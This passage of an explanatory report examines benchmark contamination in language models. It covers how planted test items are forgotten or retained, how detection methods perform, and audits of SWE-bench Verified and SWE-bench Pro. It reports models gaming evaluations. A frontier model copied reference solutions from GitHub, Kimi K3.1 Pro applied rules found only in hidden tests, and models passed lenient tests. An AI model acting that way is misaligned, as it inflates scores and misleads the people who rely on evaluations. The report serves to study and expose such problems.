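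The researchers repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by inserting four copies each of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks, and no significant effect remained on the other two. The model needed roughly 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as the 1-billion-parameter version, which matches the ratio of their sizes.

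Part of the explanation is weight decay. At each step of training, the usual procedure shrinks all the model's parameters slightly before adding an update from the current text. If the learning rate γ and the decay setting λ stay constant, an update from T steps ago keeps only the fraction

w = (1 − γλ)^T

of its original size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot even faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues used w as a cautious estimate for training runs they could not afford to repeat. They concluded that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B, a model from Meta, the first 10%. For the other 90% of the Llama run, the estimate doesn't establish forgetting.

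How much a model forgets test questions also depends on the text it trains on afterwards. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new ones, forgetting levelled off before the effect of the questions had disappeared. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger lasting effect than questions bunched at the beginning or the end. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that even spacing had the most lasting effect on translation. A popular benchmark copied across many websites is likely to appear throughout training, which makes it harder for the model to forget.

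### Traces that return after fine-tuning

The score gain from exposure to test questions may fade with further pretraining and then return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens that included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests near the start. Scores jumped, then fell to about the level of clean models, which had not seen the tests. After both groups received ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on problems that did not include the tests, the contaminated models again scored higher in nearly every case, by roughly 2 to 4 points.

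After fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two other benchmarks, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign of more general learning. That is plausible for HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises, but less convincing for GSMPlus, whose questions are edited versions of the leaked GSM8K ones. The recovered gap is also small, and the error margins leave out variation between training runs.

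Further training does not always restore the score gain from leaked test material. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's practice problems and found that this lowered the test loss of lightly contaminated models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, which were losing their memorised solutions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, in a model with 3 billion parameters, later reinforcement learning can raise the score further when the leak happens during fine-tuning.

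### From small models to frontier models

In both sets of experiments, training on fresh text reduced the effect of leaked test material. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced this effect with written solutions, and Wei and colleagues found that a model that saw test items only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. The disagreement is about which of these conditions resembles the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time.

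Frontier models train on so much text that they are more likely to forget test material. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and MATH would have to appear more than 200,000 times to make up the 2% share it had in Schaeffer's experiment. But frontier models are also much larger than the models in these experiments, and larger models memorise from fewer copies. In Bordt's results, forgetting depended on the amount of training text relative to the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, well into the range where small models forgot. The 405-billion-parameter version had less than twice that amount, a range where 12 copies of the test material still raised a small model's score by 18 points. Nobody has run an experiment with planted test material on a model that large, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds.

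Developers' own figures suggest that real leaks can matter. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's estimate that contamination may have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another, but they also cite OpenAI's conclusion that it had very little effect on GPT-4. Estimates made by matching test items to training text do not use planted leaks, so they can be wrong if the leaked items were easier than the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some recent base models can write out complete test questions with their answers, so long pretraining runs do not erase all the test material a model has seen.

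The results on forgetting are least reassuring about leaks late in training. Half of the ZebraLogic test got into Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, with no long stretch of fresh pretraining text to follow. Singh's experiment with a 31-billion-parameter model is the closest match in size, but it used invented facts, multiple-choice answers and add-on adapters. None of these experiments planted the solution to a long agent task such as a SWE-bench repair. An agent could benefit from remembering only part of such a solution, such as which file to change or the name of a parameter that the hidden tests require.

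## Can contamination be detected, and how reliable are the methods?

People checking for contamination usually have the test and the model but not the training data, so they look for behaviour that training on the test would cause, such as reciting it. But the same behaviour can have other causes. A model may predict a question's wording accurately because the question was in its training data, or because the wording is ordinary.

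### Unusually low loss on test items

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the loss is

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Training a model on a text lowers its loss on that text, so an evaluator can compute the loss on each test item and treat a low value as a sign that the model saw the item in training. This requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not release.

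Predictable text also has a low loss, so the evaluator needs a baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 0.9 on a benchmark and 1.3 on newly written questions of the same type, a gap of 0.4. A second model that never saw the benchmark has losses of 1.2 and 1.4. Its gap of 0.2 evidently comes from the benchmark's more predictable wording, so exposure can explain only about half of the first model's gap.

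Several refinements are meant to make this correction for each item. Reference methods compare the model's loss on the item with a second model's loss, by subtraction or, in LiRA, by division. Neighbourhood methods compare the item with reworded versions of itself. Min-K% needs no comparison text and averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, typically the bottom 20%, because a memorised text should contain few very unlikely tokens.

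The threshold for suspecting contamination is hard to set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that it can shift with the model family, how the model splits text into tokens, and the choice of comparison text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detection methods on finished models, including instruction-trained versions of OLMo 2. None could reliably tell which part of a benchmark the developers had trained on. For commercial models, the methods could detect differences between model families, but families differ in many ways besides exposure to one test.

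### A preference for the original order

A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*. The evaluator joins the items in their published order and computes the probability that the model gives to the whole text, working in chunks if the test is long. The evaluator then shuffles the items many times and repeats the calculation. If r of m shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, the p-value is

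p = (r + 1) / (m + 1)

If a model assigns the benchmark's original order a higher probability than each of 999 shuffled orders, p is 0.001. A model that had not seen the benchmark would produce this result once in a thousand tests. Loss thresholds do not guarantee a false positive rate in this way. The shuffling method also needs no second model or new questions.

The guarantee fails if the order is not arbitrary. If a benchmark's makers sorted the questions by topic, for example, even a model that wasn't trained on them may assign a higher probability to the published order. The method also misses contamination that didn't preserve the order, as when a developer shuffled the items before training or trained on paraphrases scattered across the web. Like the loss methods, it needs token probabilities. A positive result applies to the whole file and doesn't identify which items leaked.

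### Completing a half-shown question

An evaluator who can see only a model's output can give the model the beginning of a test question and ask for the rest. A close match with the real ending suggests that the model has seen the question, but many endings are easy to guess. After "A farmer sells 12 eggs a day at 30 cents each", a model could well continue with "How much does she earn in a week?" without having seen the question.

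A variant for multiple-choice tests hides one of the wrong options, which is harder to work out than the right one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a study in which some commercial models could guess the hidden options. A model's failure to complete a question is only weak evidence that it has not seen the question. The model may have learned the answer without the exact wording, or its later training may have taught it to answer questions instead of continuing them.

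### How the detectors fared on reasoning models

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detection methods on models that write out their working before they answer, and measured how much a developer could gain by cheating. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six complete maths and science benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5%, so contamination added 10.8 points. On two of the six benchmarks, the contaminated model also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

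To test the detectors, the researchers leaked half of each benchmark and checked whether each method could tell the leaked questions from the others. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random leaked question as more suspicious than a random unleaked one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect method 100%. A real auditor would not have the worked solutions used in training, so most methods scored text that the model wrote in response to each question. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, in percent.

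| Method | Qwen2.5-7B after contaminated fine-tuning | Same model after reinforcement learning on clean problems | Four reasoning models contaminated in their last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA (loss relative to a second model) | 89.1 | 80.1 | 52.2–65.5 |
| Loss | 75.5 | 61.3 | 55.2–62.6 |
| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 | 54.7–62.4 |
| Completing a question from its first 80% | 52.8 | 52.2 | 50.3–56.6 |
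| Loss relative to reworded questions | 50.7 | 50.4 | 46.2–52.5 |

Question completion detected contamination at close to the rate of guessing, even before any concealment. The researchers had to show the reasoning models as much as 80% of each question, because with less the models began to answer the question instead of completing it. LiRA did best, but it used a second model trained on similar data, which an auditor may not have.

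Reinforcement learning made contamination much harder to detect, but much of the score gain remained. After both stages, the contaminated model scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained on clean data in both stages. Longer training weakened detection further. With Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, LiRA's AUROC fell from 87% to 55% after 156 steps. The decline was slower in a model with 14 billion parameters, where LiRA's AUROC fell only from 88% to 85% after 64 steps.

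Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the leaked questions, so the model had not simply forgotten them. The researchers traced the effect to clipping, a common reinforcement learning technique which blocks updates that would change the model's behaviour too much. Reinforcement learning cut the loss method's AUROC by 14 points with clipping and by 2 without it. In their explanation, clipping mostly discards unusual correct answers, which are more common on questions the model hasn't seen. Training then strengthens the typical correct answers, and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on leaked ones. The mathematical argument for this assumes reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, but the main experiment used other problems, so the comparison with and without clipping is stronger evidence.

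The last column of the table covers models that could already reason well. Training them on the leaked halves raised their average scores by 3 to 12 points. The detectors did poorly because the models also became more confident on the unseen halves. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved on both the leaked and unseen halves of MuSR.

An AUROC near 50% means that a method can't pick out individual leaked questions, but a small difference over many questions can still show that something leaked. With n leaked and n unleaked questions, the standard error of the AUROC for a method that only guesses is

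√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

For OlympiadBench, with 337 questions in each half, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the 58% that the loss method achieved there on one model is more than three standard errors above chance. For AIME, with 15 questions in each half, the standard error is nearly 11 points, and 58% would be within one standard error of chance. However, auditors seldom have an unleaked half of the same test to compare with. This may be part of why a review of 55 studies, cited by Landgrebe and Smith, found no method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

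### When a model writes out the test

A model provides much stronger evidence of contamination when it recites test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four base models, which have not yet had their main instruction training, using 20 benchmarks and a method called few-shot continuation. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and then a test question, as evaluators of base models normally do. The software normally stops the model once it has answered, but the researchers let it keep writing up to a length limit and compared the extra text with the rest of the test.

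An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. The text could differ from the original in spacing and capitalisation, but paraphrases did not count. For code benchmarks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. Items in the prompt were also excluded, so a model could not score a match by finishing a question it had partly seen.

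Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base gave the clearest results. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order with their solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". On OpenBookQA, a school science test, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched completely. The table gives the percentage of items leaked on seven of the benchmarks, followed by each model's average score over all 20.

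| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
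| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The WinoGrande figures are a false alarm. The test consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must say who got the easier cases in one sentence and who got the harder cases in the other. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it, which would explain why all four models have similar rates. Even when a model's output matches a test item exactly, evaluators therefore need to check whether the model could have constructed it from the prompt.

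The last row is what the researchers call the Anti-Hack score. On this score, ERNIE falls from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model loses only 1.5 points. But marking every leaked item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17%, yet the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not recite. If the researchers had instead dropped the recited items from every benchmark, ERNIE's average would have been about 84%, still the highest.

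That figure is probably too generous, because ERNIE may have trained on items that it did not recite. The strict rule can miss many of these. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval, but ERNIE's leakage rate on it is only 6.1% because the reference solutions differ. The rate is 98.8% if only the questions are counted. GPQA gives better evidence that leaks produced some of ERNIE's lead. ERNIE solved about 76% of the GPQA questions it recited and 50% of the others, while the three other models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. The recited questions may have been easier, but exposure would give ERNIE an advantage on only those questions.

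Few-shot continuation is also limited in practice because it relies on a base model's tendency to continue a pattern, and many companies release only the finished model, or only access to it. All four models had a rate of zero on MATH-500, which means only that this method found no recited items.

### Hidden test rules that an agent repeats

Even if an agent benchmark has no answer for a model to recite, details of its hidden tests should not appear in the model's reasoning unless the model was exposed to them. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for such details in the reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as it attempted Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. They found that in 23.3% of attempts, the reasoning included rules that exist only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of the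 instructions. They found no such cases with the model's predecessor, Kimi K3.

Benchleaking repeated the experiment in two ways. In the first, each model worked normally on 63 tasks, and an automated grader checked its reasoning for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor any earlier tool output. The grader found such rules on nine tasks (14.3%) for K3.1 Pro and one (1.6%) for K3. In the second, on 66 tasks, the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that the model would go on to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 tasks (51.5%) and K3 on six (9.1%).

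One of the tasks asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't limit how high or low each voice may go, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This alone proves little, since a model that knows choral music could guess suitable ranges. K3 is a useful comparison because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of it, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, so the two share most of their knowledge of music. The newer model may still be better at guessing what a grader will check. Schaeffer and Räuker therefore edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden rules, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule, whereas a model that was good at guessing would have followed the new instruction.

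The results suggest exposure after K3's training, but they don't show what form it took. Moonshot could have trained on the text of the tests, or the model could have learned the rules through reinforcement learning on the same tasks, where only attempts that followed the rules earned a reward. The replication's percentages are rough because it had only one attempt per task and relied on an automated grader.

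### Scores on new and altered questions

Evaluators can also write new questions and see whether a model's score falls. This requires only the model's answers, and it measures performance on unfamiliar items, which is what users care about. In the best-known early example, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which predates today's language models, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept much the same ranking. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that years of repeated testing had fitted the models to the old ones.

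For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, a set of new school maths problems that matched GSM8K on measures such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Many of the strongest models' scores fell little or not at all, so the leakage of GSM8K, widespread by then, did not explain their high scores.

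MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo (2026), applies the idea to coding agents. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

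A model that had memorised the original solutions would show such a fall, but so would an uncontaminated model if the altered tasks were harder, since an added requirement gives the agent one more thing to get wrong. Benchmark-specific tuning could also explain it, because an agent that has practised on many similar tasks may follow familiar habits and overlook an unusual instruction, even if it never saw these 89. The researchers interpret the result as overfitting to the benchmark, not as proof of leakage.

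Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) shows how far scores can fall when the makers of a coding benchmark deliberately make it harder. The new version has stricter grading and bigger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The harder tasks are enough to explain Claude Opus 5.5's 9-point fall.

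Comparison with an unexposed model can separate exposure from difficulty. If the new items are harder, both models should do worse on them, and only the exposed model should also lose the benefit of having seen the old ones. An estimate of the inflation is therefore

(old score − new score) for the suspected model − (old score − new score) for the unexposed model

If a suspected model's score falls from 80% on the original tasks to 65% on altered ones, and an unexposed model's score falls from 70% to 62%, the estimated effect of contamination is 15 − 8 = 7 points. The MaxxBench replication did not include a model known to be unexposed. The scores of the two models it tested fell by similar amounts, which could mean that the altered tasks were harder for all models or that both models had an advantage on the originals.

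The subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. The FrontierCode results make that doubtful, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell by 21 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by about half as many. Some models may just be worse at large tasks. The best comparison is a model of similar ability that finished training before the old test appeared, but such models become scarce as a benchmark ages, because newer models are usually more capable and may have been trained on it. Evaluators can instead give both versions of the test to people, as Zhang and colleagues did, though a change that is easy for people may still be hard for a model.

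Comparing a model with an unexposed one also can't distinguish leaked items from benchmark-specific tuning without the right kind of new questions. New questions in exactly the old style preserve most of the benefit of tuning, so a lower score on them suggests leakage. Questions in a different style remove the benefits of both leakage and tuning. Running a model on the original questions and both new sets would help to separate the two causes.

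### What positive, negative and missing results show

A positive result is stronger evidence of contamination when it has fewer other plausible explanations. If a model recites complete questions with their answers and misspellings, it almost certainly trained on them. OpenAI used evidence of this kind when it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. A low loss on benchmark questions or a lower score on new ones is only a reason to investigate further. None of these results shows how much contamination inflated the score, because a model can recite a question that it would have answered correctly anyway.

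A negative result is usually weaker. Suppose a method flags 60% of contaminated models and 5% of clean ones, and that before the test there is an even chance that a particular model is contaminated. If the method flags the model, the probability rises to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

and if it does not, the probability falls only to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%.

The rates are invented, and real ones are hard to establish because researchers seldom know which commercial models are uncontaminated. The methods also miss different kinds of contamination. Experiments with planted test items found that models can keep most of their gain when the questions are reworded, so a steady score on paraphrases doesn't rule out contamination. Few-shot continuation would miss a model that learned the answers but not the text. Two negative results from different methods are therefore stronger evidence against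 contamination than two from similar methods.

If nobody has tested a model for contamination, readers have to judge the risk from the benchmark's history. Some exposure is likely if the benchmark has been public for years and widely copied online, but unlikely if it was released after the model's training ended. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that auditors record the time between the benchmark's release and the end of training, along with the access they had, the comparison data they used and the rate of false alarms. It also notes that an audit cannot certify future models. The difference between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro suggests that each new version needs its own audit, even if its predecessor was clean.

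### Benchmarks with regular new questions

Because detection is unreliable, some benchmark makers try to make it unnecessary by regularly adding new questions. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can restrict scoring to problems newer than the model's training data. This works only if the developer accurately reports when all training ended, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

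Scores are less precise when few new problems are available. On 100 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, too large to distinguish models that differ by 2 or 3 points. Waiting for more problems to accumulate gives the earlier ones time to leak. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that new benchmarks spread quickly to code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. This shortens the time they stay uncontaminated.

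Automation can supply more questions. For MMBench-Live, the $30 update described earlier, Liu and colleagues use a program that searches for recent images and limits some searches to those uploaded within the past year. A model checks the first ten results of each search and rewrites the search if fewer than seven suit the task. Other models write a question, an answer and a plan for checking that answer. Software tools carry out the plan on the image, and a language model works out an answer from the tools' text output without seeing the image. The program keeps the question only if the two answers agree.

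The new version showed weaker signs of memorisation than the original MMBench. But 4% of answers failed the manual check. At that rate, about 230 of its 5,900 questions would have faulty answers, and a perfect model would score only about 96%. The checking step may also skew the benchmark towards questions that the tools can handle. Writing coding tasks is harder to automate. For the first version of FrontierCode, Cognition had maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria, which takes far more skilled work than a $30 update.

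Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare models over time. If this year's model scores 70% on this year's questions and last year's model scored 65% on last year's, the difference may come from the questions. To compare the models fairly, evaluators have to run the older one on the new questions, which is impossible once its developer withdraws it. They can reuse some questions in each edition to measure changes in difficulty, but reused questions are the most likely to leak. New questions in a familiar format also do little to prevent benchmark-specific tuning, because developers can keep optimising for the format between editions.

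## What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro?

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI endorsed two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew its support from both. An audit of each found that a large share of its tasks had faulty tests. Models could also reproduce some of the SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory.

### The 500 tasks of August 2024

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024, three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from any developer. This and a check for other major problems removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. The new mix of tasks was easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar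 estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

The developers did not rate whether the tests would catch a bad fix, though they could mention it in a comment. OpenAI also warned that the tasks were probably contaminated, but AI companies still adopted the benchmark as a standard measure. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

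### Narrow tests and wide tests

Progress had slowed, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. If any of them reported a fault, another team checked it. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

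In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that a correct fix need not have. One such task comes from Pylint, which analyses Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. If an agent corrects the diagrams but gives its function another name, the tests crash before they check any diagram.

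In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour the issue did not describe. One SymPy task concerns nthroot_mod, a function that finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder on division by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution 0 in some cases. The pull request behind the task also fixed two other issues with the function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

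The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that. The actual limit could be lower, because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks, or higher, because a model can pass a faulty task if it happens to use the name or message the tests expect. The surrounding code may indicate the right choice, or the model may have memorised the original fix.

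Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how often this happens. They gave two language models the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass the tests. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). The 30 best public submissions still solved 31% of those tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the disputed requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. This time, 61% passed. Some of those are probably wrong, because incorrect patches can also pass a looser test. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the failed patches passed.

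### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

Eight months before OpenAI's audit, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, checked 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

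The two reviews evidently considered a similar number of tasks hard. An error rate of 10% means 50 faulty tasks, and if those make up 35% of the hard tasks, there are about 143 hard tasks, close to OpenAI's 138. But OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 59.4% of theirs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error on Brand and Denain's 14 out of 40 is only 7.5 percentage points. Brand and Denain don't seem to have been more lenient, either. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes.

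A more likely explanation is that OpenAI reviewed the tasks more thoroughly. With six or more engineers on a task, one of them is more likely to notice an unstated requirement. Neither review examined the easier tasks, which may partly explain why Aggarwal and Hu arrived at a higher figure for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

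### What the models remembered

OpenAI also checked whether models had already memorised the fixes. It gave GPT-5 each task's identification code, issue, reference solution and tests, and instructed it to get three other models to reproduce those details: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches. One model rated how much new information each reply contained, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the answer. All three tested models reproduced the reference solution or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini wrote out a fix to Django with the line numbers where it applied.

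OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model could recall, so the probe shows that contamination existed but not how extensive it was. A questioner that knows the answer may also steer a model towards it in ways that the check misses. Some of the published examples are weaker evidence than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the reference solution deletes those lines, so they were in the codebase before the fix and any agent attempting the task could read them.

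Memorisation raises a score most when the tests require something the issue leaves out. In the Django task described earlier, a good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably not guess the name edit_only and would fail, while GPT-5.2 could supply it from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks in which the audit found no fault, and fail the other 82. Both score about 75%. If one has also memorised the missing details of 31 faulty tasks and can therefore solve them, it scores 81%. That lead is as large as the improvement in the six months before the audit, but it would be of no use to a firm with private code.

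OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of it in training. The Django example makes this plausible, but OpenAI did not establish how many of the 31 tasks GPT-5.2 solved from memory rather than by a good guess.

### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and retracted

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, and they require larger changes than most tasks in Verified. Each task has a list of requirements that is supposed to state the details the tests check. OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in Pro than in Verified, and no model could write out a complete fix from memory.

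The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with help from Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests, which barely check the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let invited people register without an email address. In both of its tests the new user supplies an email address, so an agent could ignore the main request and still pass.

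OpenAI's own audit followed in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers examined each one, and this review identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither figure includes any faults in the 445 tasks the filter did not flag. In one broken task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line but the tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It retracted its recommendation on 8 July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported, but did not name a replacement.

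The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than 72.6% by the lower count of broken tasks, or 65.9% by the higher one. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. One reason is lenient tests, which were the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) according to the agents' review and about 69 (9.4%) according to the engineers.

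Some models also copied existing solutions. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which describes Scale AI's repaired version of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 tasks, or 15.6 points.

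Faulty tests alone cannot explain the rise of 57 points, because the tests were equally faulty at the start. The results on the repaired version suggest that much of the rise was real. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, mostly by correcting the grading files. When they changed an instruction to fix a confirmed fault, an engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks without internet access. It may have reproduced some of the fixes from its training data, since they were public before its training ended. With a score this high, the benchmark can also no longer rank the strongest models.

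### How much lenient tests add

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for lenient tests in five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each of 4,487 attempts that had passed, an AI agent listed the task's requirements, looked for any the attempt might have missed and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task asked for the behaviour it checked. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong, and the overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

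Yao and colleagues did not look for good attempts that strict tests had rejected, so the lower figure is not a corrected score. Some of the missed requirements also cover unusual cases, and a project's maintainers might accept a fix that does not handle them.

Researchers have estimated both kinds of error on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that strict tests lowered the score of each of the top 30 submissions by at most 7 to 12 points (33 to 60 tasks). They also cite SWE-ABS, a study whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the benchmark had accepted from those submissions. A rejection rate of 20% would lower a score of 75% by 15 points.

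These errors partly cancel out in the average score, but they do not affect every model equally. Loosening the strict tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and strengthening the lenient ones changed the rank of all 30. A ranking can therefore be unreliable even if the scores are about right on average.

### DeepSWE's newly written tasks

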